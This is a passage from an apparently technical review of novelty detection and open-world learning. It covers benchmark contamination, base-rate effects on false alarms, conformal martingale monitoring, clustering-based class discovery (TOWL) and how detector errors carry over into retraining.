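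Some of the overlaps came from the labels. For example, Places has a class called "hayfield", and ImageNet has one called "hay". In other images, a known object was in the background. A photograph of a flying fox, a large bat, also showed oranges, which are an ImageNet class. The stronger of two classifiers confidently recognised the oranges, which the benchmark counted as a miss. The weaker one gave a wrong answer with low confidence, which the benchmark counted as a successful detection.

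When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed such images, FPR95 fell by more than half in some cases. The Mahalanobis score improved more than MSP on each of the four collections they compared, so contamination had also hidden differences between detectors. They then built NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects), a collection of 5,879 images in 64 new classes, and checked every image themselves.

Contamination still affects current results. Shin and Kim test detectors on two near collections, SSB-hard and NINCO. If about 42% of SSB-hard contains known objects, a detector that correctly accepts 95% of those images will appear to miss about 40% of the collection. In one example from Li and colleagues, logit scores did no better than chance on the "striped" images in Textures. Bitterwolf and colleagues note that these images often show zebras, which are an ImageNet class, so contamination may explain part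 of that failure.

A carefully cleaned benchmark can still be hard. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) looked for new inputs in ImageNet's own validation set, among images that people had wrongly assigned to one of the thousand classes. One image labelled "electric ray" shows a Denison barb, a small fish. Of the 2,597 candidates they examined, the researchers confirmed 655 as new, found a known class in 962, and could not settle the remaining 980.

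With EVA02-L, a strong modern classifier, the best of 21 detectors missed 16.9% of NINCO but 65.0% of the new collection. The lower figure may be partly due to EVA02-L's earlier training on ImageNet-21k, a larger set of labelled categories that may have included some of the classes outside its final thousand. The higher figure comes from a deliberately hard selection, in which every image had already misled the people who labelled ImageNet. Images from a camera in the field would include both easy and hard cases.

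A different mistake produced the lowest score in Balachandran's study. A detector reached an AUROC of 0.326 on scanned documents, well below chance, because the benchmark designated memos as the new class even though they were in the training data. The detector had correctly scored them as familiar. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data and refitted the model, the AUROC rose to 0.911. Evaluators of open-world learners could easily repeat this mistake, because a class is no longer new once the learner has been updated on it.

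Benchmarks can also overstate the performance of a detector fitted using examples of new inputs. The usual test uses held-out images from the same collection as those examples, so a detector can score well by learning to recognise the collection. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, held out whole collections instead. For a linear detector fitted to the features of CIFAR-100 classifiers, AUROC fell from 0.945 under the usual test to 0.747. A score that used no new inputs reached 0.808, so the fitted detector did worse on unfamiliar collections even though it looked better under the usual test. The common practice of choosing a single constant on a separate validation collection did not inflate results in this way.

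### Detectors built on vision-language models

A vision-language model such as CLIP places images and text in a shared space, where a photograph of a zebra should lie close to the word "zebra". It can therefore classify images from a list of names without training on those classes, and a detector can score how well an image matches the list. Near novelty is still harder to detect than far novelty. With ImageNet as the known classes, the detector in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) missed 18.2% of images from Textures, a far dataset, and 60.9% from NINCO, a near one.

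Many of these detectors add names of things outside the known classes. A method called NegLabel scores an image as s = K/(K + N), where K is the sum of the image's similarities to the known names and N is the sum of its similarities to the added, "negative" names. If "serval" is a known name and "leopard" a negative one, an image of a leopard should match "leopard" better, which lowers its score and causes it to be flagged.

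The choice of names largely determines how well this works. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested eight vision-language models with different lists of names on the hard images from the ImageNet validation set. Names from WordNet, a general dictionary database, gave an average FPR95 of 74.6%. Asking a language model for 20 close relatives of each known class reduced the average to 58.6%. Supplying the correct names of the new classes reduced it to 13.8%, and the best model reached 6.0%. The models could represent the differences, as the oracle of Li and colleagues often could, but the detector needed someone to anticipate the new classes.

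Results also transfer poorly to other kinds of image. In *ICONIC-444* (2026), a benchmark of industrial photographs, detectors based on CLIP generally did worse than specialised ones on a task involving almonds. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2026) compared seven detectors on 17 sets of known classes. The ranking changed repeatedly between sets, and every detector missed at least 89% of new images on its worst set. Compared with a softmax score, using WordNet names improved FPR95 by 13.1 points on ImageNet but worsened it by 38.4 points on handwritten digits.

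Much of this variation comes from the difference between softmax and energy in the three-class example. The researchers call the strength of the best match "level" and its lead over the average match "sharpness". The softmax score reflects only sharpness, which works well on ImageNet. On a collection of bird species, level was far more informative, and the softmax score missed 23% of new images while the largest logit missed 2%. De la Jara and colleagues recommend retesting a detector whenever the known classes or the underlying model change, and both change each time an open-world learner adds a class.

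## Thresholds, rare novelty and false alarms

A detector can have a good AUROC and still raise most of its flags on known inputs, because known inputs usually far outnumber new ones. Suppose a camera takes 10,000 photographs, and 1% show species that its classifier has not learned. The threshold accepts 95% of known photographs, and the FPR95 is 40%, so the detector misses 40% of the new ones. The table shows the results for this case and for one in which only 0.1% of the photographs show new species.

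| Illustration | 1% new | 0.1% new |
|---|---|---|
| Known photographs | 9,900 | 9,990 |
| New photographs | 100 | 10 |
| False alarms (5% of known) | 495 | about 500 |
| Correct flags (60% of new) | 60 | 6 |
| Misses (40% of new) | 40 | 4 |
| Share of flags that are right | 60/555, about 11% | 6/506, about 1% |

A miss rate of 40% is realistic. The best detectors that Rozumnyi and colleagues tested had lower miss rates on NINCO and higher ones on the researchers' own, harder collection.

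### The base-rate calculation

If a share π of inputs is new, and the detector flags a share d of new inputs and a share a of known ones, the share of flags that are correct is πd / (πd + (1 − π)a). AUROC and FPR95 depend on how the detector scores each group, not on π, so neither reflects the drop in this share when new inputs are rare. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), a study of software that looks for early cancer, warns that a model with a low false-alarm rate can still produce a prohibitive number of false alarms when real cases are rare.

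Catching more of the new inputs barely raises the share of flags that are right. If the detector in the first column caught all 100, that share would be only 17%. To make half of its flags right while still catching 60, it would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.6%. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) concludes that the false-alarm rate is also the limiting factor for software that detects break-ins to computer systems.

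Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured the effect with a detector that looked for sudden price moves as a sign of a major US economic announcement. They could check every detection against the official calendars. They ran the same detector on three sets of dates:

| Dates searched | Share with a real announcement | Share of detections that were false |
|---|---|---|
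| Federal Reserve meetings | 100% | 0% |
| First Fridays of the month (jobs figures) | 82% | 9.0% |
| Business days 6 to 16 (inflation figures) | 10.5% | 81.7% |

Someone who had tested the detector only on the first two sets would have expected about 95% of its detections in the third to be right. Only 18.3% were, close to the 17.7% that the formula above predicts. A test in which nearly every case is real gives almost no information about the false-alarm rate. A test with equal numbers of known and new photographs would also be misleading, because 92% of the flags from the detector in the illustration would be right in that test.

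The share of new inputs can also change which detector is best. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compared detectors of AI-generated images. An ensemble of detectors had a false-alarm rate 9.4 times as high as that of one detector. If 1% of images were synthetic, only 13% of the ensemble's alerts would be right, compared with 57% of the other detector's.

*Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* excluded species with fewer than ten images in an interval from its main evaluation, although it notes that these species are often of the greatest ecological interest.

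### Choosing a threshold

Designers usually have plenty of known inputs but few or no new ones. Known inputs are enough to set a tolerable false-alarm rate, as *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) points out, but balancing false alarms against misses would require examples of new inputs. The usual rule of accepting 95% of known inputs therefore doesn't control the miss rate. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak, 2024) reports that this rule accepted between 60% and 96% of new inputs as known on the OpenOOD benchmark.

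In some applications a miss is much worse than a false alarm. If a brain scan shows an unfamiliar disease, a miss means the model diagnoses a disease it knows or calls the scan normal. A false alarm only takes up a doctor's time. Vishwakarma and colleagues therefore limit the miss rate, for example to 5%. At first, their system sends every input to an expert. As labels accumulate, it begins to accept the most familiar-looking inputs without review. The expert also labels a small random sample of the accepted inputs, because otherwise nobody would find the misses.

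With high probability, this keeps the miss rate below the limit as long as the kinds of new input don't change. But the system learns about misses only from new inputs, so finding a usable threshold takes at least ten times as long when 0.1% of inputs are new as when 1% are. *ASAT* (2025) uses the same kind of feedback to improve the score as well as the threshold.

*Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) found that a single threshold can also produce very different false-alarm rates for different known classes. If buffalo set off the detector more often than zebras, a season with more buffalo will raise the overall rate. In the first column of the illustration, an increase of one percentage point would add 99 false alarms, more than the 60 correct flags. The appearance of known inputs can change too. In *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*,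 Balachandran (2026) set thresholds to give 10% false alarms on the training data but got 19.4% on the known inputs in the test data.

Another option is to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are false. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) compares each input with a reference set of known inputs and gives it a p-value, which is roughly the share of the reference set that looks at least as unfamiliar. It then limits the false discovery rate by judging many p-values together. This limit holds on average over possible reference sets, so the rate may be higher with a particular set.

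### One input or the whole stream

A system can also test whether its inputs as a whole have changed. In the illustration, a camera that sees only known species would flag about 500 of its 10,000 photographs, give or take about 22 by chance. If 1% of the photographs show new species, it would flag about 555. That increase is fairly good evidence of a change, even though most of the individual flags are wrong. If 0.1% show new species, the total rises by about five, which is well within chance variation.

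A test of the whole stream can detect changes that involve no novel inputs, such as buffalo replacing zebras in an area, but it can't identify which photographs show leopards and won't detect a lone leopard.

An ordinary statistical test is designed for one look at a sample of fixed size. When a monitor repeats the test as data arrive, each repetition adds another chance of error. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) simulated a method with a 10% error rate at any fixed sample size. Under continuous monitoring, its error rate quickly exceeded 10%. Standard corrections for repeated testing fixed this but made real changes harder to detect.

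### Betting against "nothing has changed"

Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, use a method that allows continuous monitoring, called a conformal test martingale. A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value, like a gambler's money in a fair game. The method bets imaginary money against the hypothesis that nothing has changed:

1. Score the new observation. The score can be its distance from the training data or, if the correct answer is available, the model's error.
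2. Rank it. Let L be the number of scores so far that are lower and E the number that are equal, including the new score itself. The conformal p-value is p = (L + θE)/n, where n is the number of observations and θ is a random number between 0 and 1. Illustration: a photograph that looks less familiar than 89 of the previous 99 gets a p between 0.89 and 0.90. If nothing has changed, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely.
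3. Settle the bet. The starting capital is 1, and each observation multiplies it by 1 + ε(p − 0.5). Choosing ε = 1 bets on high ranks, −1 on low ranks, and 0 places no bet. The multiplier averages 1 if nothing has changed, so the game is fair. Vovk and colleagues split the capital among the three choices and move a little between them at each step.
4. Raise an alarm if the capital reaches 100. Illustration: with all the capital on high ranks, a p of 0.9 multiplies it by 1.4, and fourteen in a row take it from 1 to 111. No single observation can multiply it by more than 1.5.

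If nothing has changed, the chance that the capital ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs. This follows from Ville's inequality, by which capital that starts at 1 in a fair game has a probability of at most 1/c of ever reaching c. If the chance were higher, the expected capital would be greater than 1 and the game would not be fair.

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the observations is equally probable. Independent draws from one fixed distribution satisfy this. A camera's photographs often don't, because an animal may trigger several in a row and different species are active by day and by night. The capital could then grow even though nothing important has changed. Vovk and colleagues suggest adding observations in shuffled batches, which removes irrelevant patterns within each batch.

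They tested the method on models that predict wine quality, training on white wines and then switching to red. They ran three martingales, which together have at most a 3% chance of a false alarm. In one setup, all three reached roughly 10⁷⁰. In a separate comparison with one martingale, the delay before an alarm depended strongly on the score. The median alarm came after 55 red wines with a neural network's signed errors, 29 with a score that measured only distance from the training data, and 720 with the absolute errors of another model.

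The capital shrinks when nothing changes. After a million simulated observations, its median was about 10⁻¹⁷²⁰, so it would have to recover from an enormous loss before a later change could raise an alarm. Two older techniques, CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts, avoid this by measuring how much the capital has grown since earlier points in the stream. They instead guarantee a minimum average time to a false alarm.

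The time between false alarms can vary widely around that average. Vovk and colleagues simulated a Shiryaev–Roberts monitor meant to run for a million observations between false alarms. The mean was 1.125 million, but a quarter of the false alarms came within about 320,000 observations.

Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, proved that the standard method's detection delay can grow in proportion to how late the change comes. Their version starts a new bet at every observation and gives the bets weights that add up to no more than 1. It keeps the stronger guarantee, a limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm, while its delay grows only with the logarithm of the time before the change. In the simulation where the change came latest, it detected the change about 350 times faster than the standard method.

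### Harmful and harmless shifts

A change in the inputs does not always make a model's predictions worse. Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect novelty detector, and even it flagged many altered images that the classifier got right.

Podkopaev and Ramdas propose raising an alarm only when the model's risk, meaning its average loss, has increased by more than a chosen tolerance. Their monitor calculates an upper bound on the original risk and a lower bound on the average risk since deployment, and raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than the tolerance. For example, if the original error rate is at most 12% and the tolerance is 5 percentage points, the monitor raises an alarm once the average error rate since deployment is almost certainly above 17%. The designer chooses the maximum chance of ever raising a false alarm.

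The researchers tested a classifier of handwritten digits on several kinds of distortion, with a tolerance of 10 points. Only "translate", which shifts the digits' position, was consistently harmful, although it arguably looks the least harmful to a person. When they added fog to photographs, only the heaviest fog consistently caused a significant loss of performance.

This method needs the correct labels for at least some inputs, although they can arrive late. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) reduce the number needed by having another model label the remaining inputs. They use the inputs with true labels to measure how far the other model's labels distort the estimated risk, then correct for it. The limit on false alarms holds even if the labelling model is poor. Methods that use no true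 labels rely on assumptions about the monitored model that are hard to check.

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) instead modifies the martingale to tolerate mild changes in the inputs. A second martingale, which uses only the inputs and not the labels, detects such changes. When it detects one, the system estimates which inputs have become more common and gives similar earlier observations more weight in the ranking. If the adjustment works, the main martingale stops growing. In a test on medical spending data, the weighted martingale raised no alarm, whereas a standard one did, even though the model's predicted ranges had become more likely to contain the right answer.

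When the relation between inputs and labels changed, WATCH raised an alarm after 116 observations on average, compared with 537 for a monitor that tracked the loss. Standard martingales were about as fast. WATCH's two martingales also help identify the cause of an alarm. If only the main one rises, the correct labels have probably changed, as when the authorities add zebras to the list of protected species. Like the loss monitor, the main martingale requires correct labels.

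Risk monitoring can't replace a novelty detector for rare new classes. If leopards are a new class and appear in 1% of photographs, misclassifying every leopard raises the error rate by at most one percentage point, so a monitor that tolerates a five-point rise would never respond.

### Deliberate triggering

Attackers may also try to manipulate the detector. They could submit many unusual inputs to overwhelm the reviewers, or fill the buffer with similar examples so that the system learns a class of their choosing. If the detector updates its model of normal inputs from those it accepts, an attacker could shift that model gradually with inputs that each look only slightly unusual. Defenders can limit how much the input stream can change the detector. Balachandran describes earlier work by Kloft and Laskov (2012), who calculated how far an attacker could move one kind of detector while its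 false-alarm rate stayed within a limit. Balachandran's own method compares every candidate for the detector's memory with a fixed reserve of trusted data. Attackers can't alter the reserve, so the method's limit on wrong admissions holds even if they adapt to the defence.

But a fixed reserve can become outdated. Balachandran proves that harmless drift and deliberate contamination can produce identical streams of unlabelled inputs. With 5% contamination, a method that uses no labels and keeps false alarms at 10% under harmless drift can detect at most 69% of the contaminating inputs in the worst case. Labelling a random sample of accepted inputs, as Vishwakarma and colleagues do, can help distinguish drift from contamination.

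## From a flagged input to a decision to learn

A flag alone is not enough to decide whether a system should learn. In the illustration where 1% of a camera's photographs show new species, only about 11% of the flags are correct. Triggers are rules for turning flags into updates. With the simplest triggers, the system updates after a single flagged input. With more cautious ones, it first waits for several similar inputs or asks a person what the input is.

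### Learning from a single input

Stephen Grossberg introduced adaptive resonance theory (ART) in 1976 as a theory of human cognition. Networks based on it create a new category whenever an input matches none of the existing ones closely enough. Carpenter, Grossberg and Rosen (1991), in *Fuzzy ART*, describe a version that stores each category as a box, bounded by the smallest and largest value of every feature among its members. The network turns an input a, a list of M features between 0 and 1, into a list twice as long, I = (a, 1 − a). It stores a box with lowest corner u and highest corner v in the same form, as w = (u, 1 − v). It then works through four steps:

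1. Rank the categories by |I ∧ w| / (α + |w|). The symbol ∧ takes the smaller of the two numbers at each position, the bars add up a list, and α is a small positive constant.
2. Test the highest-ranked category. It passes if |I ∧ w| / |I| ≥ ρ, where ρ is a threshold called vigilance.
3. If the category passes, stretch its box just far enough to include the input. If it fails, test the next one.
4. If every category fails, create a new one from the input.

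For example, a camera might measure each animal's size and how spotted it is. The serval box runs from 0.3 to 0.4 in size and from 0.7 to 0.8 in spots, so w = (0.3, 0.7, 0.6, 0.2). A leopard with size 0.7 and spots 0.9 gives I = (0.7, 0.9, 0.3, 0.1). The smaller values at each position are 0.3, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, which add up to 1.4. The numbers in I add up to 2, so the match is 1.4/2 = 0.7. With a vigilance of 0.8, the serval category fails, and if the other categories fail too, the leopard gets a new category. With a vigilance of 0.6, the network assigns the leopard to the serval category and expands the serval box to include it.

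That merger would be permanent, because boxes can grow but never shrink. Vigilance limits how far they grow. The sides of a box can't add up to more than M(1 − ρ), which is 0.4 in the illustration with ρ = 0.8, and a box covering both the servals and the leopard would need 0.6. At very high vigilance, nearly every input becomes its own category. *A Survey of Adaptive Resonance Theory Neural Network Models for Engineering Applications* (Brito da Silva, Elnabarawy and Wunsch, 2019) points out that the designer has to choose the vigilance instead of the number of categories, which is also difficult. It lists the effect of input order as another open problem.

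Carpenter and colleagues wanted networks to learn rare events at once. They argue that ordinary training by backpropagation tends to average a rare event with similar common ones, even if its consequences are different. An ART network can learn a leopard from one example. It changes only the category it selects, so its record of zebras stays intact. To protect a new category from noise, the researchers suggest learning its first example in full and then adjusting it more slowly. But the network still creates the category after one failed match, so a single zebra in bad light can produce a new category. *Deep ARTMAP* (2025), a design for learning categories in a hierarchy, still uses the vigilance test, checking candidate categories against ρ one at a time.

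An unfamiliar input gives a model little to learn if the model already handles it correctly. Platt (1991), in *A Resource-Allocating Network for Function Interpolation*, therefore added a condition on the error. His network predicts a number by adding up the outputs of units, each of which responds only to inputs near its centre c. It adds a unit when both of these conditions hold:

- ‖I − c_nearest‖ > δ, meaning that the input is far from every existing centre.
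- ‖y* − y‖ > ε, meaning that the network's output y is far from the correct output y*.

Otherwise, the network makes small adjustments to its existing units. The distance δ starts large and shrinks during training, so the network learns the broad shape of the function before its details.

Suppose the network estimates an animal's weight from the same two features. The leopard is at (0.7, 0.9), and the nearest centre, at (0.35, 0.75), came from a serval, so the distance is 0.38. The network estimates 15 kg, but the animal weighs 55 kg. With δ = 0.2 and ε = 5 kg, both the distance and the 40 kg error exceed their thresholds. The network therefore adds a unit at the leopard's position with a height of 40 kg, equal to the error, which immediately corrects its estimate there. If the animal had weighed 17 kg, the error would have been only 2 kg, and the network would only have made small adjustments.

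Even a justified new unit changes the estimates at neighbouring centres. Platt makes each unit's width proportional to its distance from the nearest centre, with a factor of 0.87 in his experiments. At that width, the leopard unit in the illustration adds about 11 kg to the estimate at the serval's centre, which later adjustments have to remove.

Platt tested the rule on a chaotic series of numbers, in which the network had to predict later values from earlier ones. With ε set to zero, the network added units based effectively on distance alone, and it grew to 189 units with a normalised error of 0.055. Raising ε to 0.02 reduced it to 143 units with an error of 0.054, so about a quarter of the units had been unnecessary. Raising ε further to 0.05 left 50 units but increased the error to 0.071.

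Platt's rule separates novelty from the need to learn, but it requires the correct output. Data-stream researchers call the wait for a true label "latency". According to *Fuzzy approach for classification and novelty detection in data streams*, most applications are built on the assumption that the labels will never arrive. Without labels, a camera's classifier can measure how much a leopard differs from the animals it was trained on, but it can't check whether its classification was wrong.

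### Waiting for a group

Without labels, a system can look for repetition. A sensor glitch may produce one strange input, while a new class should produce many that resemble each other. *Olindda* (Spinosa, Carvalho and Gama, 2007) uses clustering to detect new concepts and changes to existing ones in a data stream. It extends single-class classification, in which a system learns one "normal" class and tests later inputs against it. *MINAS*, a later algorithm, handles several known classes and several new ones. It starts from labelled data and marks inputs its model can't classify as unknown. When groups of unknown inputs form valid patterns, it adds those patterns to the model.

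The True Open-World Learner (TOWL) of Jafarzadeh and colleagues applies the idea to photographs and adds more checks. They built seven versions with different classifiers. The one that did best with few new classes uses a modified extreme value machine, which estimates how likely an input at a given distance from a class's examples is to belong to that class. It works like this:

1. Score the photograph. Let q be the highest probability for any class. TOWL gives "unknown" a score of 1 − q.
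2. Flag it if "unknown" scores higher than every class, which happens when q is below 0.5.
3. Hold it in the buffer until more than 250 flagged photographs have accumulated. (Another passage in the paper gives the threshold as 50.)
4. Cluster the buffer. An algorithm called Finch links photographs to their nearest neighbours and returns several possible groupings, from many small clusters to a few large ones. It does not need to know the number of classes beforehand.
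5. Set aside clusters with fewer than 20 photographs. Some of the classifiers could learn from as few as five, but small clusters are often fragments of a larger class.
6. Reject mixed clusters. TOWL measures how widely the features in each cluster vary, and a small classifier uses these measurements to predict whether the cluster contains several classes. Birds and flowers can end up together, for example, because some photographs show both.
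7. Learn each remaining cluster as a new class, with a pseudo-label. The network that computes the features stays frozen, which limits forgetting. All other photographs stay in the buffer until a later class covers them.

In the original extreme value machine, each class extended half the distance to its nearest neighbour. Jafarzadeh and colleagues reduced this to 45% for the known classes, to leave room for a new class between two known ones. New classes start with far fewer examples than the known classes, so the researchers let them cover more space.

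### Results on ImageNet

Jafarzadeh and colleagues trained the system on ImageNet's thousand classes and then gave it a stream of 5,000 photographs. Half showed known classes, and half showed 5, 10, 25 or 50 new ones. The score combines classification accuracy on photographs of known classes with a measure of how well the system grouped photographs of new ones. A photograph adds nothing to the score if the system treats a known class as new or a new class as known.

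The table gives average scores on the last 1,000 photographs. "Managed" means the system applies the buffer, size and quality rules above. The last column shows the best unmanaged combination of detector and classifier that the researchers tested.

| New classes | Photographs of each | Managed | Same classifier, unmanaged | Best unmanaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | 0.594 | 0.461 | 0.552 |
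| 10 | 250 | 0.557 | 0.438 | 0.481 |
| 25 | 100 | 0.467 | 0.444 | 0.471 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.404 | 0.460 | 0.486 |

Management helped considerably when there were few new classes with many photographs each, and hurt when there were many new classes with few photographs each. Jafarzadeh and colleagues write that TOWL also beat the unmanaged systems with 25 new classes, but in their figures the best unmanaged system is slightly ahead. With 50 new classes, the best of the seven managed versions scored 0.442, and the best unmanaged system scored 0.486.

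The minimum cluster size of 20 probably explains much of this reversal. If every flag is correct and the new classes are equally common, the first 250 flagged photographs contain about 50 of each class when there are 5 new classes, and 25 of each when there are 10. With 25 new classes there are only about 10 of each, and with 50 only 5, which are too few to form a cluster. With 50 new classes, even perfect detection and clustering would not gather 20 photographs of a typical class until 2,000 of the 5,000 photographs had appeared. This explanation is an inference, because the researchers did not vary the minimum size on its own.

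They did vary the quality check, training a strict version to accept only the purest cluster from a validation run and a looser one to accept the five purest. The managed results in the table match those of the strict version. The next table gives median scores for the same features and classifier, along with those of a system that learned nothing new and one that received the correct labels.

| New classes | No learning | No quality check | Strict check | Loose check | Correct labels |
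|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.477 | 0.553 | 0.597 | 0.573 | 0.722 |
| 10 | 0.387 | 0.506 | 0.558 | 0.556 | 0.643 |
| 25 | 0.337 | 0.424 | 0.465 | 0.496 | 0.580 |
| 50 | 0.330 | 0.404 | 0.403 | 0.453 | 0.525 |

With 5 new classes, the strict check worked best, and the system improved about half as much as it would have with correct labels. With 50, the strict check was no better than no check, while the loose one helped. A designer would therefore need to know roughly how many new classes to expect before choosing how strict to make the check, and that number is hard to know in an open world.

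The score may also understate what the system learned. One cluster showed tree trunks and another treetops. Both are reasonable groups, but ImageNet labels these photographs by the species or genus of the tree, so the clusters lowered the score. Jafarzadeh and colleagues recommend having people check the clusters before relying on such comparisons.

### The cost of waiting

Half of the photographs in the ImageNet streams came from new classes, but the share is far smaller for a camera in the field. The next table is for the earlier detector, which catches 60% of new inputs and flags 5% of known ones. In this example, the camera takes 100 photographs a day and leopards are the only new species.

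| Illustration | Leopards are 1% of photographs | Leopards are 0.1% of photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait for the first correct flag | 167 photographs | 1,667 photographs |
| False alarms by then | about 8 | about 83 |
| Average wait for 20 correct flags | 3,333 photographs (33 days) | 33,333 photographs (333 days) |
| Flagged photographs stored by then | about 185 | about 1,690 |

As the first two rows show, a system that learned immediately from every flag could make 8 mistaken updates before it learned about leopards, or 83 if leopards were rarer. Waiting for 20 similar photographs avoids most of these mistakes, but it takes a month in the first case and nearly a year in the second. Until then, the camera mislabels or rejects every leopard.

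The delay could easily be longer. If the clustering algorithm separates daytime photographs from infrared ones taken at night, each group needs its own 20. In the first case, a rule that also requires 250 flags, as TOWL does, would take about 45 days. Jafarzadeh and colleagues describe a trade-off in which higher thresholds give better clusters but slower learning.

Limited memory can turn a delay into a permanent failure. Suppose the camera can keep only the latest 1,000 flagged photographs. If leopards appear in 0.1% of all the photographs it takes, the buffer contains about 12 leopard photographs at any time, because the camera deletes old ones as new false alarms arrive. The group would rarely, if ever, reach 20, however long the camera ran. A larger buffer or a detector with fewer false alarms would solve this.

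Some classes are too rare to fill any buffer. In Scout's New Hampshire data, the species that the detector never flagged averaged 3 appearances, so a minimum of 20 photographs would exclude them even if detection were perfect. It would also exclude some of the species that Scout learned, which averaged 20 appearances.

Waiting also doesn't protect against errors that repeat. A week of fog can produce 20 similar photographs of zebras, which pass a size test as easily as 20 photographs of leopards would. The quality check can't catch this error because the photographs do all show one class.

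### Asking instead of waiting

A system can learn sooner if someone tells it what the new input is. Liu and colleagues use the robot that greets hotel guests to illustrate a framework called SOLA, short for Self-initiated Open-world continual Learning and Adaptation. In SOLA, the system itself decides when to learn and obtains the labels, with no engineer involved. Several modules come into play between the flag and the update:

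- Relevance: does the new thing matter for the task? A self-driving car can ignore unfamiliar objects in shops along the street.
- Characterisation: what is known about it? For an object on the road, the car needs to establish whether it is moving and in which direction. It can also compare the object with familiar ones.
- Response: the system plans what to do, which may include learning. If the hotel robot sees something that looks like a dog, it tells an employee, takes pictures and asks for a name to use as the label.
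- Risk assessment: how bad would a mistake be? If characterisation fails, the system falls back on a low-risk default, such as slowing the car down.
- Interaction: the system asks a person, or another agent, for labels or instructions.

A decision to learn is therefore only one possible response. *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents* (Liu, Robertson and colleagues, 2021), an earlier description of the framework, notes that a one-off anomaly may be new without needing a class of its own. The system may also need to learn how to act. If the car meets an unfamiliar black patch, it can ask the passenger, who may say that the patch is tar, or it can copy another car that has just driven over the patch safely. If the car later slips on a similar patch, it should raise its estimate of the risk.

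Liu and colleagues describe a working chatbot called CML that turns typed commands into actions such as switching on a light. Developers give it a few sample phrases for each action, and a command counts as new if it matches none of them. If a user types "turn off the light in the kitchen" and CML has only the phrase "switch off the light", it finds the most similar actions and asks which one the user meant. After the user picks one, CML stores "turn off the light in [place]" as another phrase for that action. One confirmed example is enough, so CML needs no buffer, and the new phrase works for every later user.

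Mazumder and Liu (2022), in *Lifelong and Continual Learning Dialogue Systems*, argue that an assistant with many users would become very knowledgeable if it learned even a little from each of them. But it could also learn a wrong answer from one user and repeat it to everyone else.

These safeguards avoid the drawbacks of waiting but have others. Questions take up people's time, so CML limits how many it asks. If it can't roughly interpret a command, it asks the user to rephrase, because a list of irrelevant options could make the user lose confidence in the system. The relevance check can exclude a class permanently if it wrongly dismisses the first examples. Characterisation requires a lot of prior knowledge, such as the hotel robot's ability to recognise people and luggage. Because each conversation yields only a few examples, the learner has to work well with very little data.

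Scout (2026) avoids some of these drawbacks because it relies on GPT-5 and public images. It can add a species after one correct flag, even if the camera never photographs that species again. But this works only for species that GPT-5 can name and other people have photographed, so it would not help a factory camera that photographs a kind of defect nobody has seen before.

CML handles only simple commands. Liu and colleagues say researchers have done little work on characterising new inputs or learning how to respond to them. They also expect any such system to pick up some incorrect knowledge, and list finding and revising it without human help as an open problem.

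## How detection errors enter what is learned

An open-world learner trains on inputs that its own detector has sorted, so the detector's mistakes can become wrong labels in the training data. In the earlier illustration, a camera takes 10,000 photographs, 100 of which show species its classifier has not learned. Suppose all 100 show leopards. The detector flags 60 of them, along with 495 photographs of known species, and accepts the other 40 as known. The system then trains on all these photographs without anyone checking them.

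### Misses, false alarms and mixed groups

A miss adds photographs of a new animal to a known class. The classifier labels each of the 40 accepted leopard photographs as the known species it most resembles. If all 40 go to the serval class, which has 200 genuine photographs, leopards make up 17% of the enlarged class (40 of 240), and using it for training teaches the classifier to label leopards as servals. Spread over fifty species, the same photographs would add fewer than one error to each class on average.

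In practice, missed novel objects tend to be labelled as similar known classes. In *NEST*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested a model that had learned 20 kinds of object and had no label for anything else. It labelled trucks as cars in 66% of cases. The resemblance can be slight, though. In *YOLOOC*, Wan, Xiang and Zhou (2024) show a photograph of two bears that a similar model labelled as a cow and a bird.

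False alarms can split a known class. If 20 of the 495 false alarms show zebras in fog, they may form a group that the system learns as a new species. The classifier then has two labels for zebras, and counts that use only the original label will be too low. If the original class also loses its foggy photographs, the next version of the classifier will be worse at recognising zebras in fog.

A mixed group produces a class that matches no real species. In the illustration, known animals make up 89% of the buffer. Even if a clustering algorithm puts all 60 leopards in one group and excludes nine-tenths of the false alarms, about 50 photographs of other animals remain, and only 55% of the new class shows leopards. Jafarzadeh and colleagues warn that once current systems merge two classes, no later step can separate them. Too many clusters are also a problem, because each class then covers only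 part of an animal's range of appearances.

### How one round of errors affects the next

The next detector learns what is normal from the altered classes. Suppose the detector uses one feature, which averages 0 for servals and 2.25 for leopards, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. It flags anything more than two standard deviations from the serval average. This rule flags about 5% of servals and misses about 40% of leopards, as in the camera example.

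The missed leopards are the ones most like servals, with an average value of about 1.3. Adding 40 of them to 200 servals raises the class's average to 0.21 and its standard deviation to 1.06. The same rule now accepts values up to 2.33, so the next detector misses 53% of leopards. Its false-alarm rate on servals falls from 4.6% to 3.9%, so a designer who tested it only on known species would conclude that it had improved.

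False alarms have the opposite effect. If the system rebuilds the serval class from only the servals the detector accepted, the class loses its extremes and its standard deviation falls to 0.88. The two-standard-deviation rule then flags 7.9% of servals.

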